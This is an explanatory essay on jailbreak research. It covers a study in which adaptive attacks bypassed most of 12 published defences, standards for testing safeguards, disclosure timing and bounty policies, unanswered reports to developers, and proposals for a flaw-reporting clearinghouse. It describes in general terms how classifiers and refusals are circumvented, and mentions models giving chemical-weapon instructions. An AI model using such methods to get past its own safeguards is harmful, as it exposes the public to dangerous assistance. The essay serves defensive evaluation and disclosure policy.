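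### Twelve defences that failed

The difference between fixed and changing attacks also affects how researchers judge a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. They bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The defences included warnings added to the model's instructions, further training, separate detectors and checks meant to stay hidden from attackers.

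Most of the original evaluations had used old collections of attack prompts, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. A defence may have been trained on an old attack, in which case blocking it proves little. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, and one of the 12 defences they tested was a Google product. They warn that the rates for different defences aren't comparable, since each came from its own test. They studied each defence mainly by itself, whereas a complete hosted service could have noticed the attempts and closed the accounts. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the original evaluations, but weaker evidence about how the defences would perform as one layer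 among several. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited part of a larger system because these stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### What a sound evaluation needs

A sound test is adaptive and uses an attacker who knows how the defence works. Real attackers often learn a defence's design eventually, and a defence that depends on secrecy fails when they do.

Automated attacks alone aren't enough to test a safeguard. On a selection of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in an online contest together succeeded on all of them. A single participant would presumably have done worse, but a developer who had run only the automated search would have wrongly concluded that nearly a third of the cases were safe.

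Testers also need to report how much effort they spent. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could break each defence at all, and they give little credit to a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day. Cryptographers use a similar standard. For a hosted model, however, a day of expensive computing may be enough to make an attack unprofitable, as the earlier break-even calculation showed, and it gives the provider time to notice. A developer could address both whether a defence breaks and how much effort that takes by publishing the attack's success rate after, say, 100, 10,000 and a million queries.

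Human reviewers should check the automated grades, as Nasr and colleagues did for their successful attacks. The evaluation should also include harmless requests, to measure false positives. Even a careful test that finds no successful attack shows only that the attackers involved failed with the budget they had. Nasr and colleagues therefore advise researchers to try to break their own defences before publishing them, and then to make it easy for others to try.

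### Did attack research improve the safeguards in use?

The clearest public example of a repair prompted by an attack is the exchange classifier described earlier, which Anthropic built after testers exploited the gap between its separate input and output classifiers.

OpenAI says that new training techniques made GPT-6 Astra much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer sessions. It bases this on its own tests and on a programme in which people inside and outside the company attacked the model and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. The higher refusal rate on hostile cybersecurity prompts, described earlier, supports the claim. But OpenAI changed the training and fixed individual jailbreaks during the same period, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reported attacks.

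The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of a 10-minute and a 7-hour jailbreak, described earlier, comes from outside the companies. By the time of the second jailbreak, someone had fixed at least the weakness that a public attack had exploited in the first system. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If so, the comparison may understate the improvement, because the experts had probably improved by the time they attacked the second system. Davies still thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

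Davies' team found one model much harder to jailbreak on biological misuse than on other harmful subjects, which may be another sign that testing leads to repairs. Biology is where the companies offer their bounties and where government teams have concentrated much of their work. But companies also spend most on classifiers for biology, so the effects of testing and spending are hard to separate. The timing of individual repairs would be better evidence. If developers published the dates of each report and repair, and the result of replaying the attack on later models, outsiders could see whether reports led to lasting improvements.

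### Publishing an attack

Publishing an attack lets every developer repair the weakness and lets other researchers check the claim. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could misuse their methods, but argue that withholding them would be more dangerous because companies would keep deploying defences that only appear to work.

Publication also helps people who could never have found the attack themselves. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks to get help with weapons. The institute's ten-minute success shows that a published attack can still work if the developer hasn't repaired the weakness.

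Many researchers therefore tell the developer everything and the public only part of it, as the institute and FAR.AI did with the attacks described earlier. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tells developers first about flaws that could soon help an attacker do serious harm, including universal jailbreaks, and keeps its freedom to publish its research. Partial disclosure can leave readers unable to repeat an attack, so they have to trust the people who reported it.

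The length of the delay matters as well. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that someone else will find the same jailbreak. The chance that at least one other person has found it is 27% after three months and 72% after a year:

chance of rediscovery after m months = 1 − 0.9ᵐ

A short delay before publishing a jailbreak gives the developer time to fix the flaw while attackers probably don't know about it. After a year, an attacker may well know about it already, so withholding it mostly keeps customers and other developers uninformed.

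From January 2027, Anthropic will generally give other companies 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws that its models find in their software before it makes the flaws public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports the company's reasoning that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Yet Anthropic forbids participants in its jailbreak bounty to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and sets no end date for the ban. It has some reason to treat the two differently, because a repaired jailbreak may have variants that still work, whereas a software patch usually removes the flaw from every machine that installs it. That would justify a longer delay or withholding the exact prompts, but hardly an indefinite ban on saying that the jailbreak existed.

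### Why researchers keep findings to themselves

A researcher who tests a model for dangerous answers behaves much like an attacker. She sends many harmful requests, rewrites them after each refusal and may use several accounts. This behaviour usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and account-level monitoring is meant to catch it, so she could lose the account she needs for her other work. According to AI Frontiers, companies' promises not to take legal action against researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks, which many security programmes exclude.

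Anthropic's free test copy reduces this risk for people the company has accepted, but not for someone who finds a jailbreak by chance during ordinary use. That person could apply to a bounty programme and sign an NDA, but could then warn other developers only with the company's consent. Yet in its own security policy, Anthropic encourages anyone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it to each company.

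Some people who find a jailbreak prefer to publish it on social media, where they at least get credit, while others keep it to themselves. A bounty that opens for only a month or two gives researchers a reason to save discoveries for the next one, and a bounty that pays mainly for universal jailbreaks gives them a reason to hold back a partial jailbreak until they can extend it. Nobody can count the jailbreaks held back in this way. Permanent programmes should make waiting less attractive, as should payments for partial successes, which OpenAI may make at its discretion.

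Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 researchers. It includes legal wording that companies could adopt to protect people who look for flaws in good faith, and a checklist of what responsible testing requires. A company would still have to distinguish those people from criminals who claim to be researchers, as the extortionist of 2025 did. It could ask testers to register beforehand, but this would exclude people who find flaws by accident. It could instead promise leniency to anyone who reports promptly, which would be hard to abuse for long.

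After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks in that model. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. AI Frontiers suspects that Anthropic is more open here than in its biology programme because of pressure after the suspension. Biological instructions may also be riskier to publish, since people can't be protected with a patch as software can, but that doesn't justify stopping researchers from warning other developers.

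### Reports that went unanswered

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who later co-wrote the AI Frontiers article, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address the company gives for problems with its models. He attached screenshots with redacted evidence of clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is only his side of the story, and xAI may have acted on the report without telling him. Nine months later, though, FAR.AI found in tests that Grok 4.5 was the easiest to jailbreak of the four models it ranked, and chemical weapons were among the subjects on which Grok failed.

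Barton-Cooper and his co-author Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, also tried Google's two options for users, a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe answers and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither let them explain how a jailbreak worked or promised that anybody would act. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Even Gleave, whose organisation tests models for several developers before release, says companies listen to him but dispute how serious his findings are and set their own timetable for repairs.

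The article suggests that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. If a company records a danger and fails to fix it, anyone later harmed can more easily make a negligence case. This is plausible, but the article has no direct evidence that such fear affected any particular report, and having too few staff to answer reports could produce the same silence.

Companies are sometimes slow even when they do respond. Anthropic had known for weeks about the cover story that LayerX used on Claude when the press reported it. Repairs to the software around models can be slow too. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes dozens of flaws that the firm Alt Security found in programs built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. By late November, fixes were available for the five flaws the firm had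 made public, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. Researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, so publicity may not have led to the five fixes.

### One report for several companies

Attacks often transfer between models, so a jailbreak reported to one company may also work on its competitors' products. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to share such information, but outsiders can't see how often they do.

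Longpre and Appel want a central body to receive flaw reports in a standard form and pass them to every company affected. AI Frontiers proposes a clearinghouse with more duties. It would grade each jailbreak by a published standard, notify developers and governments together, set a deadline for disclosure, and pay the researcher from a fund the companies support. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long repairs took, which are the figures needed to judge whether reports lead to repairs. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, does this kind of testing and might benefit from the plan, but the idea is much older. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988.

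The deadline would be harder to set for jailbreaks. Suppose three companies need one, three and ten weeks to repair the same weakness. If the clearinghouse publishes after four weeks, the third company's customers could be exposed to copycat attacks for six weeks. If it waits for the slowest company, that company has little reason to hurry. Waiting might achieve nothing for an open-weight model, since existing copies can stay unrepaired. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks that criminals and intelligence services would want to steal. It could reduce the risk of theft by deleting the prompts once every company has confirmed its repair, but the companies would then need their own copies for regression tests.

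In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. Researchers can now report flaws through an established intermediary instead of looking for the right person at each company. The tool is at an early stage, and developers don't have to respond to the reports it delivers.
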